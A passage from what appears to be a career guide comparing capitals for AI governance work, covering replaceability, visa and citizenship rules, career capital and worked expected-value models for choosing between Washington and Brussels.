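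Others work on the same subject but do different tasks. The European Commission lists six units in the AI Office, including one for excellence in AI and robotics. That unit's staff may compete with the safety unit for money and managers' attention, but hiring ten more of them would leave the engineer's tasks undone.

The 2022 estimate that about five full-time people from effective altruism worked on EU AI governance is no longer a useful guide to how crowded the work is. It predates the AI Office by two years and counts only members of the movement, although officials with no connection to effective altruism can do the same work for the same reasons. Anyone still relying on it would put the value of the next person at 0.182, about seven times the figure for a safety unit of 40.

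### Who would otherwise get the job

Taking a job adds a worker to a field only if the post would otherwise have stayed empty. Usually the employer would have hired the runner-up, so the gain is the difference between the two candidates' work plus whatever good the runner-up does instead. When deciding whether to accept, the successful candidate also has to subtract the good they would have done elsewhere.

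Suppose a candidate would do 10 units of good a year in a post and the runner-up would do 9. If the candidate takes the post and the runner-up goes to a think tank and adds 4 units there, the gain is 1 + 4 = 5. If the runner-up goes back to selling insurance, the gain is 1. A candidate who could do 3 units of good in another job would do more good by taking the post in the first case and the other job in the second.

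The 4 units also have to be net of displacement, because the runner-up may have taken the think-tank job from a third person. If the number of jobs is fixed, somebody at the end of the chain leaves the field, so a newcomer doesn't make the field bigger. The newcomer can still improve it by being better than the people they displace, or by shifting people into jobs that suit them better.

The Federation of American Scientists runs a fellowship for people who want to turn an idea about AI safety into policy. More than 3,700 people applied in 2026, according to the federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Even if only one in a hundred was strong, that would make 37 strong candidates, and the last one chosen was probably little better than the first one turned down. But the fellows work on their own proposals. One, for example, wants federally funded research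 centres to check frontier models against the government's classified tests, under the executive order of June 2026. A runner-up of equal ability might have picked a less useful topic, so the choice of topic could matter more than the difference in talent.

Filling a vacancy is different, and the AI Office has had important ones. Applications to be its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and Transformer found the post still empty the following autumn. If nobody suitable had applied, a qualified applicant could have added most of a year's work, minus whatever colleagues were already covering. But if slow administration was the cause, one more application would only have waited with the others. Transformer's report supports both explanations. Few European citizens have the expertise, the pay is far below what AI companies offer, and hiring takes so long that candidates accept other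 jobs while they wait. At least two people also left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025. Before applying for a vacancy like this, it is worth asking how many candidates reached the final interview in the previous round.

Founders don't take a job that another candidate would have filled, so they can add a whole organisation's work. They add less if somebody else would have founded something similar a year later, or if their staff and money would otherwise have gone to other useful work. A new group in Brussels that hires three people away from the AI Office has to do more good than those three would have done there. A grant likewise adds little if another funder would have paid.

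Creating posts avoids part of the problem, because a person who takes an existing job at CAISI might only displace another applicant. CAISI received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, and a House bill would raise this to $20 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the extra money would pay for at most 28 of them. Somebody who made the bill 10 percentage points more likely to pass would add almost three posts in expectation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned lawmakers at the same hearing that testing experts can easily earn more in the private sector, so some of the new posts might stay empty.

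### What the landscape review found neglected

Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, commissioned Dickens's review to find useful projects that too few people were working on. Dickens concluded that too few people in the field try to get safety policies adopted, compared with the number who research them. Dickens's recommendations include talking to policymakers about the risk of extinction and writing legislation to reduce it.

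The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, gives a quick estimate that putting safety ideas into practice gets less than a tenth as much funding as research. Dickens also cites an estimate by Jason Green-Lowe, who had run an advocacy group, that there are three governance researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe based it on LinkedIn profiles, which don't show how much time researchers spend briefing officials.

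Having three researchers for every advocate doesn't by itself show that advocacy is neglected. On the logarithmic model, if research and advocacy matter equally, the next advocate adds about three times as much as the next researcher. If research matters three times as much, the two add the same and the ratio is right. Dickens gives two reasons to think advocacy deserves a larger share. People already have some idea of how to regulate AI safety, so further research probably has diminishing returns. Research also takes a long time to have an effect, and by the time researchers agree on the best policies it may be too late to use them. The second reason is much weaker for someone who expects AGI in 2050.

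The review also names work on how AI will affect animals. Dickens thinks there might be a 20 per cent chance that AI that serves humans well would still turn out badly for animals, while this work gets much less than 20 per cent as much money as AI safety. Rethink Priorities puts the share below 5 per cent. The argument depends on the logarithmic model, in which the value of an extra pound falls in proportion to the money already there.

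Dickens acknowledges that the review took three months, that they spent only an hour on some topics, and that they had no background in policy, though they interviewed people who did. Dickens made no serious attempt to measure how much work goes into research and advocacy. They favour a moratorium on frontier AI development, though they say that none of the main recommendations depends on that view.

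A larger limitation is that Dickens chose to examine advocacy and animals partly because they already seemed neglected, and only then listed the organisations and projects in them. The review is therefore better evidence about gaps within advocacy than about whether advocacy is more neglected than technical research, which Dickens did not examine in the same way.

The review doesn't compare jurisdictions either. Dickens considered mainly the United States when judging whether policy could succeed, because most of the top AI companies are there. The field as a whole could be short of people who can draft safety bills while Sacramento, where three organisations sponsored SB 53, has too many and Abuja has none. Someone who accepts the review's conclusion still needs to find out who already drafts bills in the capital they have in mind.

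## Access, fit and career capital

Citizenship, security vetting, visas, language and party history can each rule out a capital, even one that is short of people who can draft AI bills. Most of these take only an afternoon to check, so it makes sense to check them before estimating anything else.

### Who can hold a government post

Most US federal jobs require citizenship. Most White House jobs, and many in defence, intelligence and foreign policy, also require a security clearance, which only citizens can get. 80,000 Hours says that vetting can take from a few months to more than a year, and that past drug use or worrying foreign ties can make it harder to pass. Some members of Congress hire green card holders (permanent residents) for their offices, though 80,000 Hours warns that these jobs are even harder to get without citizenship.

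Party history matters most for political appointments. The president appoints roughly 4,000 people across the executive branch, about 225 of them in the White House and its associated offices. These posts almost always go to supporters of the president's party, so a donation to the other party can rule someone out until that party wins the presidency. Career officials are formally nonpartisan and stay on under the next president. But they take a long time to reach senior posts, and 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step into AI policy.

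The EU institutions normally hire only citizens of member states. Applicants also need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. Most Dutch lawyers would meet this language requirement, but an Irish lawyer who speaks only English would not.

Britain's civil service is open to British and Irish citizens, and to Commonwealth citizens who have the right to work in the country. EU citizens qualify mainly if they settled in Britain before the end of 2020. A Nigerian or Canadian with a work visa can therefore apply for most posts, while a French citizen who moved to London last year usually can't. Some posts, especially in intelligence and security, are open only to British citizens.

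The AI Security Institute has been more flexible about nationality than most of the civil service, and in its job advertisements it has encouraged people who don't meet the standard rules to apply. They still have to pass vetting, which above the basic level usually requires three to five years' residence in Britain.

China's civil service is closed to foreigners, and China does not recognise dual nationality. Foreign nonprofits must register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor, or run temporary activities through a Chinese partner. Foreigners who want to work inside the country are left with university posts, exchanges and companies. 80,000 Hours treats China-related AI safety and governance as a separate career path, and much of the work can be done from outside China, for example by analysing Chinese AI policy for a think tank in Washington or London. The main requirement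 for that work is good Mandarin. Living in China for a long time, or working for a Chinese institution, may count against an applicant for a US security clearance, so an American who wants both to work in China and to hold a clearance should get advice on vetting before moving.

### The cost and odds of a US work visa

Outside government, a foreigner in Washington mainly needs the right to work. Harvard Law School's *International Student Guide Public Interest Hiring for Noncitizens* points out that every US employer has to check this. The usual visa for graduates is the H-1B, which lets an employer hire a skilled foreigner for several years. Most employers compete for 85,000 new visas a year and can apply only if they are selected in a lottery each March.

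Since 2026 the H-1B visa lottery has favoured higher salaries. The government sorts jobs into four wage levels for their occupation and area, and gives a worker one entry at the lowest level and four at the highest, according to Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026). If each entry had a 30 per cent chance, workers at the four levels would have chances of about 30, 51, 66 and 76 per cent (1 − 0.7^*k* for *k* entries).

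These percentages are illustrative, but they resemble what immigration lawyers saw. In Bloomberg Law's *Workers' H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* (2026), several firms reported success rates well over 50 per cent, up from about one in three in previous years. One firm's largest clients had rates between 44 and 71 per cent. Geo News (2026) reported from official figures that registrations fell by 38.5 per cent to 211,600, which improved the odds, and that only 17.7 per cent of those selected were at the lowest wage level. A first job at an advocacy group is likely to be at one of the two lower levels, so a junior policy worker's odds are probably worse than average.

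The table shows the main charges in early December 2026, all of which fall on the employer.

| Charge | When it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **$215 registration fee** | Each entry in the 2026 lottery | In force |
| **About $3,380 in filing fees** | Most H-1B petitions | In force |
| **$100,000 payment** | Most new hires from abroad | Blocked by courts, with appeals pending |
| **$103,265 fee** | Every petition that goes through the lottery | Proposed |

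*FY 2027 H-1B Cap Initial Registration Period Opens on March 4* (2026), a notice from the US immigration service (USCIS), gives the registration fee. National Law Review's *First Circuit Keeps Block on H-1B $100,000 Fee* (2026) gives the filing fees.

President Trump introduced the $100,000 payment in September 2025. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026 as an unlawful tax, and an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling. Trump still extended the payment to September 2027, and a second judge, in California, then blocked it. Immigration officials have begun approving petitions without it, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee*. The other large charge comes from a separate proposal, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026). Public comment closed in September.

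The two large charges would affect different employers. Universities and nonprofit research organisations can hire H-1B workers outside the lottery and would be exempt from the proposed fee, according to the American Institute of Physics. The older payment has no such exemption. A Washington think tank that qualifies as a research organisation could hire an analyst from London without the lottery and pay only the ordinary fees, but the hire would cost $100,000 more if the government won its appeals. An advocacy group probably wouldn't qualify, so it would have to win a place in the lottery. It might also soon have to pay $103,265 even for a graduate already living in Washington, and few small nonprofits could justify that for a junior post.

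Salaries may also become a problem. A rule that would raise the minimum pay for sponsored workers reached its last stage of review in November, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes*. The version proposed in March would raise the entry-level minimum from the 17th to the 34th percentile of local pay for the occupation. The final rule could apply before the 2027 lottery.

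Some people can avoid the H-1B. Adams and Reese's *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* (2026) suggests that employers consider the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, the L-1 for transfers within a company, the TN for Canadians and Mexicans in certain professions, and the E-3 for Australians. An Australian may therefore have much better prospects in Washington than an equally qualified German.

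Another route starts with an American degree. A court blocked a rule that would have limited many students' stays to four years at a time, the day before it was due to take effect in September, according to Pabian Law (2026). Even without that rule, getting from a student visa to a work visa, a green card and then citizenship can take more than ten years, and some people never manage it. A 25-year-old European who starts now to work in the US government is therefore betting that many important decisions will still be open in the late 2030s. Before becoming a citizen, they could still influence policy by working at a think tank or university.

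Foreigners doing technical work also risk losing access to frontier models. The June 2026 order against Anthropic covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. If a similar order were issued, a German who tests these models for an American nonprofit could lose access while American colleagues kept theirs.

### How far each kind of work depends on place

Location matters most for government posts, followed by advocacy and national think tanks, while people can do research and some grant-making from almost anywhere. But a funder who never visits a country will find it hard to tell which of its organisations are good. The table shows what work is open to foreigners in each capital.

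| | Washington | Brussels | London | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government posts** | Very few | Rare exceptions for people from outside the EU | Many, for Irish and Commonwealth citizens | None |
| **Legislators' staff** | Some offices take green card holders | Mostly EU citizens | Open with the right to work and vetting | None |
| **Advocacy and think tanks** | Open with the right to work | Open with the right to work | Open with the right to work | Very limited |
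| **Research and some funding roles** | Often possible from abroad | Often possible from abroad | Often possible from abroad | Possible from abroad with good Mandarin |

A foreigner can sometimes influence a government without working for it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and he led an international report on AI safety that the British government commissioned. Such invitations go to people who are already well known, so they don't help beginners.

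### Fit and comparative advantage

Personal fit helps to choose among the places that the rules leave open. It depends more on the job than on the city. 80,000 Hours describes congressional offices as fast, social and political, with weeks of more than 60 hours when Congress is in session. Federal agencies tend to reward technical knowledge and patience with procedure, and think tanks suit people who can spend months on a question and then explain the answer in two pages. Someone who would hate working in Congress might do well at an agency in the same city. But places also have their own cultures. Networking and status matter a lot in Washington, and people who find this draining are more likely to burn out there.

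Comparative advantage is about how a group should divide up the work, and dividing it well can mean that someone doesn't take the job where they would do best. Suppose Ana and Ben can both legally work in Brussels and Washington, and each city has one vacancy. The table shows how many units of good each person would do in a year in each city.

| | Brussels | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 9 | 8 |
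| **Ben** | 7 | 2 |

Ana and Ben would do more good in total if Ana worked in Washington and Ben in Brussels, even though Ana is better than Ben at both jobs and would do more good in Brussels herself. With Ana in Washington and Ben in Brussels, they do 8 + 7 = 15 units of good. The other way round, they do 9 + 2 = 11. Ana does one unit less by leaving Brussels to Ben, but he does five more there than he would in Washington.

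The result depends on the vacancies and on who else is available. If Brussels had room for both, they would do 16 units there, so Ana should stay even if the Washington job went unfilled. If a third person could do 8 units in Washington, Ana would have no reason to move. Real applicants seldom know who their Ben is, so a rough substitute is to ask what they have that few other people with the same aims have. Plenty of people in AI governance could write a memo for a congressional office, but not many can read Korean legislation or hold a post in the Polish civil service.

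The earliest advice for Europeans in the effective altruism movement, written before Britain left the EU, relied heavily on this idea. It concluded that fit and comparative advantage made the best case for working on European governance, and that the more general reasons were fairly weak. Later advice on career paths for Europeans listed three factors: how much good an average career on the path does, how well the path suits the person, and the person's starting point, meaning the career capital they already have compared with what the path requires. In the formula for the value of work, the first factor combines R with an average worker's Δ, while the other two adjust Δ for the individual.

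When the early advice was written, there was no AI Act, AI Office or AI Security Institute, and DeepMind was the only leading developer in Europe. The AI Office's enforcement powers have since strengthened the general case for Brussels, though their effect on how developers train models is still unproven. Nationality also matters more now. EU citizens could once join most of the British civil service, and the early advice called American immigration the biggest obstacle for Europeans before anyone had proposed six-figure visa fees. Both changes strengthen the argument from comparative advantage, because people whose nationality qualifies them for a particular government's posts are harder to replace.

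### What transfers between capitals

Career capital consists of knowledge, contacts, credentials and reputation. Some of these keep their value better than others after a move, so someone who expects to change cities should consider which kinds a job provides as well as how much.

Knowledge of AI itself transfers almost completely between jobs. The people who left the EU's AI Office for the British institute could expect the same models and many of the same testing problems. Knowledge of how a government reaches decisions transfers much less. An expert on how the Commission consults member states has to learn from scratch how congressional committees work, although the habit of asking who can block a proposal is useful anywhere.

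Contacts are the least transferable career capital, unless they deal with several governments. An AI Office lawyer who has spent two years questioning frontier developers will know some of their policy staff, who also work with officials in London and Washington. Moving from a national ministry to an international organisation also tends to be easier than the reverse, because such organisations mostly coordinate national governments and value people who know how a government works.

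A degree from a famous university helps in most capitals, but its value can vary between administrations. According to 80,000 Hours, 41 per cent of mid-level and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees under President Biden, compared with 21 per cent in Trump's first term. Other credentials are tied to one country. An American security clearance makes its holder more attractive for other cleared posts in Washington, but does not entitle them to one in London.

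Whether a person's reputation helps them in a new place depends on what they are known for. A good record of testing models impresses people in every capital, but a record of getting European rules passed may impress a Washington think tank and put off a Republican congressional office, because of the American suspicion of foreign regulation that Leicht describes.

This helps resolve the disagreement in the EA Forum debate about whether political capital earned in Brussels counts in Washington. The reader who described a halo effect was talking mainly about reputation and credentials, while Nicolas's reply was about knowledge and contacts, so both can be right. The commenter who called the claims overstated was judging political capital as a whole, and contacts are a large part of it.

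Career histories give some support to each side. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch politician, became known for her work on technology during ten years in the European Parliament, then moved to Stanford University in 2019. Her reputation clearly carried over to the US, but she went to a university rather than the US government, and she later returned to European policy as another of the chairs of the Code of Practice. Helen Toner, an Australian, studied Chinese AI in Beijing before joining CSET in Washington, where knowledge of China was in demand. Both are well known, and nobody has counted the former Brussels assistants who applied unsuccessfully to Washington think tanks.

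The career capital someone gains in Brussels should be compared with what they could have gained in Washington over the same years, which depends heavily on their citizenship. An American who spends three years at a Brussels think tank could have spent them working in Congress and building a network there. A Spaniard without a green card could not have had most of those jobs. For the Spaniard, three years in the EU's AI Office may be better preparation even for a Washington think tank, because few analysts there have enforced a law against a frontier developer.

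### Keeping other options open

Some posts are also useful to people who later decide to work on something other than AI. This is called option value, and it is part of C in the formula. Junior congressional staff often cover many subjects, so an aide who handles AI this year could move to pandemics or farm animal welfare without changing employer. A permanent European Commission official can apply to other departments, whereas someone on a fixed-term contract in the AI Office has less freedom to move within the institution.

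Keeping options open is worth more to people who are likely to change their minds. Suppose a specialised job is worth 10 units if someone stays in AI governance and nothing if they leave, while a broader job is worth 8 if they stay and 6 if they leave. With a 30 per cent chance of leaving, the specialised job is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 units on average, and the broader one 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4. The two are equal when the chance of leaving is 25 per cent. The specialised job is the better choice for someone who is nearly certain to stay, but many people in their early twenties overestimate how likely they are to do so.

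A post can also close off options. Working for a foreign government, for example, can make it harder to get an American security clearance, so an American who wants experience in both Washington and a foreign ministry may do better to get the clearance first. They would still have to report the foreign work, and might lose the clearance over it.

### General experience first, or AI now

In a guide, 80,000 Hours warns beginners against focusing too narrowly on AI jobs. It recommends learning how policy works in whichever job teaches that best, then moving to AI later with better contacts and skills. It makes an exception for people who expect the key decisions soon. *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) introduced the guide to 80,000 Hours' newsletter readers that February, so the advice does not account for the US government's interventions that summer.

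A simple model shows why the two pieces of advice differ. Suppose decisions stop mattering after *T* years, and general preparation takes *t* years and then multiplies the good someone does each year by *m*. Preparing first does more good if *m* × (*T* − *t*) is greater than *T*, or equivalently if *m* is greater than *T* ÷ (*T* − *t*).

| Years until the decisions are over | Two years of general work must multiply impact by more than | A six-year doctorate must multiply it by more than |
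|---|---|---|
| **30** | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| **10** | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| **5** | 1.67 | Never worthwhile |
| **3** | 3 | Never worthwhile |

Over 30 years, almost any useful preparation is worth the time. With five years left, two years in a good congressional office would have to make someone at least 1.67 times as effective to be worthwhile, which it might, because beginners without contacts achieve so little. With three years left, it would have to triple their impact, which is much less likely. This fits 80,000 Hours' view that most people should invest in at least some career capital unless they are highly confident that AGI is very close, and that doctorates are usually not worth the time for people who want policy careers.

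The model assumes that people do no good while they are preparing, which undervalues the work of a congressional aide who happens to be in the job when an AI bill arrives. It also assumes that the good they do later is spread evenly over their remaining years. If most of it will come from one or two policy windows, being ready when they open matters most, and someone halfway through a doctorate in the wrong city won't be ready.

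People who advise getting general experience first also assume there will still be a way into AI work later. That assumption was safer when the field was small and fewer people applied for each fellowship. Even so, 80,000 Hours thinks too few people combine technical and policy knowledge, and that people overestimate how long it takes to become useful more often than they underestimate it.

People who specialise now are assuming that a beginner can get a worthwhile AI post and that what they learn will stay relevant. Narrow knowledge can go out of date quickly. Experts on President Biden's AI order lost most of their subject when Trump revoked it, while people who knew how the Commerce Department writes export rules were suddenly in demand when it applied those rules to AI models.

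Some jobs avoid much of the conflict. An American graduate could apply to the office of a member of Congress who sits on a committee that handles AI, such as the House science committee. Few of these posts require more than a bachelor's degree, and 80,000 Hours says that a strong intern can reach an influential policy role in two to three years. For a European, a post in a national ministry that deals with the AI Office would offer a similar mix, without the need to get a visa or enter a lottery.

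## Combining the criteria in a decision

Someone who has ruled out the places where they can't work usually has two or three left, and each is likely to be better on some criteria than on others. For instance, Washington has more power over AI than Brussels, but an EU citizen may find it much easier to change a decision in Brussels. The formula for the value of work, V = Σ P(s) · R(s) · Δ(s) + C, puts such advantages on one scale. The worked examples below show which beliefs decide a comparison. Their numbers are invented and aren't estimates of the real places.

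### An EU citizen choosing between Washington and Brussels

Suppose that relevance (R) is 100 for the United States and 15 for the EU. An Italian policy analyst has two five-year options. At a Washington think tank, the analyst would add 1 in 100,000 to the chance that the US government handles AI well. In the EU's AI Office, where an Italian can hold an official post, the analyst would add 1 in 10,000 to the chance that the EU does. With a single scenario, and leaving out career capital for now:

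- **Washington:** 100 × 0.00001 = 0.0010
- **Brussels:** 15 × 0.0001 = 0.0015

Brussels is the better choice even though the United States is nearly seven times as relevant, because the analyst is ten times as likely to make the difference in Brussels. The analyst doesn't need to know either chance exactly, only whether the chance in Brussels is more than 100 ÷ 15, or about 6.7, times the chance in the United States. People who have worked in both places may have a sensible opinion about whether an Italian is seven times as likely to change a decision in Brussels as in the United States, though they could hardly say whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50,000.

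In a fast scenario, AI develops so quickly that the EU's relevance falls from 15 to 3, while that of the United States stays at 100. If the probability of this scenario is *p*, Brussels is worth 0.0001 × (15 × (1 − *p*) + 3 × *p*), which simplifies to 0.0001 × (15 − 12*p*). Washington is still worth 0.0010. Brussels is therefore the better choice only if 15 − 12*p* is greater than 10, which means *p* must be below 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

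| Probability of the fast scenario | Brussels | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0.00150 | 0.00100 |
| **20%** | 0.00126 | 0.00100 |
| **42%** | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |
| **60%** | 0.00078 | 0.00100 |
| **100%** | 0.00030 | 0.00100 |

The table assumes that the analyst is equally effective in both scenarios, which may be wrong for Washington. If fast progress means that the main decisions are made before the analyst gets a visa, Δ in Washington is zero in that scenario, and Washington is worth 0.0010 × (1 − *p*). Brussels is then the better choice at every value of *p*. Expecting fast progress is a good reason to choose Washington only for someone who can get there before those decisions are made.

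### The same choice for an American

An American analyst can hold federal posts but not most jobs in the EU institutions. Suppose this analyst would add 5 in 100,000 in Washington and 2 in 100,000 at an advocacy group in Brussels. Washington is then worth 100 × 0.00005 = 0.0050 and Brussels 15 × 0.00002 = 0.0003. The threshold is still 100 / 15 = 6.7, because it depends only on the relevance of the two places, but the American's ratio is 2 / 5 = 0.4.

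For the American, Washington would come out ahead by 0.0050 to 0.0020 even if the EU were as relevant as the United States. Brussels would come out ahead only if the EU were more than two and a half times as relevant, so the American can choose without forming a view on the Brussels Effect. The Italian does need a view on it, because Brussels and Washington tie if the EU's relevance drops from 15 to 10.

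Career capital matters most when the result is close. Suppose the Italian puts the probability of the fast scenario at 30 per cent, which makes Brussels worth 0.00114. The Italian also hopes to join an international body later, and expects the skills and contacts from the Washington job to be worth 0.0005 there and those from the Brussels job 0.0003. The totals are then 0.00150 for Washington and 0.00144 for Brussels, so Washington becomes the better choice. For the American to choose Brussels, its career capital would have to be worth 0.0047 more than Washington's, which is nearly the whole direct value of the Washington job.

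80,000 Hours suggests comparing career capital by asking whom one would meet in a job, what one would learn about policymaking, which skills one would get feedback on, and how strong a credential the job is. The answers won't produce a figure like 0.0003, but a gap of 0.00006 between two invented totals is effectively a tie, and the Italian could reasonably choose based on salary or family.

### Multiplying and adding

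Many people compare options by giving each one marks out of ten on several criteria and taking an average, perhaps with more weight on some criteria than others. This is a weighted factor model. It works badly when every criterion has to be met for the work to do any good. Take a German who is considering a US federal agency and a ministry in Berlin:

| | Relevance | Openness of officials | Neglectedness | Access | Average | Product |
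|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US federal agency** | 10 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| **Ministry in Berlin** | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5.5 | 840 |

The average puts the agency first, although the German can't work there. *Weighted factor models*, a post on the EA Forum, warns of this mistake and recommends the weighted geometric mean for many such comparisons. This mean is the product of the scores, each raised to the power of its weight, so a zero on any criterion makes the total zero.

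The post makes an exception for criteria that do not multiply, such as career capital (C), which the formula adds at the end.

Adding is also safe if the scores are logarithms. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, two extra points on any factor represent a tenfold improvement, so adding points is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. On this scale, Washington leads Brussels by about 1.65 points for relevance, while Brussels leads by 2 points for the Italian's chance of making a difference. Brussels therefore leads overall by 0.35 points, which is the same factor of 1.5 as before. No score can represent zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so impossible options have to come off the list before scoring.

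Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start charities, uses weighted sums to compare ideas. Its *Weighted Factor Model* explains that when criteria are multiplied instead, one very large number can swamp everything else. For example, if somebody guesses that a project would affect a billion animals, its tiny chance of success hardly seems to matter. In a weighted sum, each criterion can contribute only up to a fixed maximum, so a wild guess does limited damage. But the maximum also limits the effect of real differences. If one government is 30 times as relevant as another, scores of 10 and 5 hide most of that difference.

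Charity Entrepreneurship expected to give the model between a quarter and a half of the weight in its final decisions. The rest would go to cost-effectiveness estimates, experts' views and the researchers' judgement. Giving a model a similar weight seems about right for choosing a place too. Someone who multiplies rough estimates and also scores each place out of ten can look for the reason when the two methods disagree.

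Charity Entrepreneurship also converts raw figures to z-scores, which show how many standard deviations an option is above or below the average of all the options. This prevents a criterion from dominating just because the researchers used a wider range of marks for it. *Your tools aren't perfect*, another EA Forum post, argues that z-scores introduce problems of their own. One is that removing an option can change the gap between the others. Suppose relevance is 100 for the United States, 15 for the EU and 5 for Britain. The EU's z-score is then only 0.23 higher than Britain's, but if we remove the United States, the gap grows to 2. A French citizen who can't work in Washington could therefore get a different answer about Brussels and London depending on whether Washington was in the spreadsheet.

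### What published rankings can teach

The published ranking closest to this question is the Effective Institutions Project's *A landscape analysis of institutional improvement* (March 2022), which compares institutions. A working group started with 1,207 candidates, took nominations from 30 experts, and profiled 41 institutions. It then built a model with more than 1,700 variables to estimate what a well-designed $100 million effort might achieve at each one, taking into account how easy the institution was to influence and how much it would have improved anyway.

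One version of the ranking covered existential risk, the risk of a disaster from which humanity never recovers. Its top ten were four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI), the British AI laboratory DeepMind, three US government bodies (the president's executive office, the National Security Council and Congress), the European Union and the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party. These ten accounted for over 70 per cent of the total opportunity across the 41 institutions.

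This supports taking the choice of place seriously, since opportunities seem to be very unevenly spread. The ranking is much less useful for deciding where one person should go. A $100 million programme can hire people with any passport and wait for years, whereas an Italian analyst has one passport and one career. The project also took only 250 to 300 hours. It relied on a database of risk estimates in which AI scored far higher than other dangers, so institutions involved in AI were likely to rank highest.

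Readers of the analysis doubted that an institution's capacity for change had much effect on the ranking. The lead author, Ian David Moss, replied that the model assumed larger and more bureaucratic institutions were harder to influence. Yet of the 13 institutions that ranked highest in either version, eight were also among those that experts named most often when asked only about power. Effective Institutions Project concluded that it makes sense to start with the most powerful institutions. But its researchers may have known so little about how easily each institution could be changed that power decided the ranking by default. Anyone who scores capitals from a distance runs the same risk, because it is much easier to read about an office's power than about how open its staff are to change.

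The list is also out of date. Neither Anthropic nor the US Commerce Department was in the top ten, and four years later the department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. The working group advised against acting on the ranking without more research. It later turned to specific projects, and Effective Institutions Project reported that it had found nearly 200 opportunities and made preliminary evaluations of 45 of them.

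Animal charities have gone further in ranking countries. *Spotting Opportunities for Global Expansion* (Arora, 2021) introduced Mercy For Animals' index of 60 countries, which combines 19 indicators into scores for scale, tractability and global influence, weighted 25, 55 and 20 per cent. The index includes global influence because other countries may copy an influential one. R includes the Brussels Effect for a similar reason.

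Mercy For Animals' *FAOI Methodology* multiplies a country's three scores, so a very low one isn't hidden by averaging. But each score is itself an average, so a country where campaigning is nearly impossible could still score well on tractability because of its schools and internet access. A similar index for AI should check for barriers such as a legal ban on foreign nonprofits separately, before scoring.

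The weights are also hard to interpret. A statistical analysis gave tractability a weight of 69 per cent, based on how much of the variation between countries each group of indicators accounted for. But 14 of the 19 indicators are about tractability, so a high figure was likely, and it doesn't show how much tractability matters to animals. Staff and experts then settled on 55 per cent. Unequal weights can also reverse a comparison. If one country has ten times the scale of another and a third of its tractability, simply multiplying the two makes the first country 3.3 times as good, but with the charity's weights it comes out slightly worse (10^0.25 × (1/3)^0.55 = 0.97).

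In the results, the United States scored 55.4, Brazil 34.2, Britain 26.2 and the Netherlands 26.0. Mercy For Animals' *FAOI Use Guide* (2023) tells readers to treat Britain and the Netherlands as equal, and to ignore small differences in rank below the top three. The score leaves out neglectedness because the researchers couldn't compile a reliable list of animal groups in each country. The guide shows it separately, based on donations, and says a charity that likes starting new movements may want a neglected country, while one that works through local partners may want a less neglected one.

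Charity Entrepreneurship has also ranked countries, to decide where new animal charities should start. It rated 22 countries on nine criteria, including regulation of nonprofits, animal protection laws and English proficiency, and spent at most five hours on each country. Canada, the United States and Taiwan ranked highest overall. Brazil, Mexico and Japan ranked highest for work on how farmers produce animals, and Australia and Lithuania for work on what people eat. China did not appear on any of these lists, although it has nearly half of the world's farmed animals.

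The three lists have no country in common. The most useful lesson for AI governance is probably that "the best place for AI governance work", like "the best country for helping animals", may mean little until someone specifies the work. The researchers also noted that Indian states, some larger than most countries, are often easier to change than the national government. Scoring the United States as one place would similarly overlook California as a separate option.

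### How the decision differs by who is making it

A job seeker usually chooses one job from two or three offers, so the main task is to estimate Δ for each one. General facts about a capital matter less than whether the job includes any drafting, who reads the drafts and who else applied.

An advocacy group can hire local people, so its founders' citizenship matters less. But it has to pay for an office, and what it does in one place can affect its standing in another. Leicht worries about safety advocates damaging their American allies, and the calculation can include that damage as a negative Δ. Suppose an American group could open a Brussels office that adds 5 in 100,000 to the chance of good EU policy, worth 15 × 0.00005 = 0.00075. If the publicity lowers the chance of good policy in Washington by 1 in 100,000, the group loses 100 × 0.00001 = 0.0010, which is more than it gains in Brussels.

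A group can also adapt its work to the place. According to Mercy For Animals' *FAOI Considerations and Influence on Our Global Strategy*, the charity tries to change laws and company policies where tractability is high, and concentrates on public awareness where it is moderate. In democracies where tractability is low, it supports local organisations. Under authoritarian governments, it may look for individual officials with the power to act. Similarly, where a parliament is unreceptive, an AI governance group could train local researchers for a few years before proposing any law.

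Researchers can influence several governments with one piece of work, so they should add up its value across places. Suppose a method for checking companies' incident reports would add 1 in 200,000 in Washington and 1 in 50,000 in Brussels. Its total value is 0.0005 + 0.0003 = 0.0008. A commentary on one article of the AI Act might add 1 in 20,000 in Brussels and nothing elsewhere, for a total of 0.00075. The method is worth slightly more, although it does less in either city than the commentary does in Brussels. A researcher's choice of topic may therefore matter more than the choice of city, provided that somebody in each capital will read the work.

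Funders have the most freedom, because they can divide money between places. Whether they should is a question of its own.

### Concentrating or spreading

The basic case for concentration is that money does the most good in the best place. If a donor estimates that a grant is worth 0.0015 in Brussels and 0.0010 in Washington, giving half to each produces an average of 0.00125, which is less than giving everything to Brussels. This holds even if the donor is unsure which place is better, because Brussels is still their best guess. Concentration also saves effort, since a funder has to know a country's organisations well to choose among them. It also avoids spreading money across several tiny grants, which may not pay for a single useful post.

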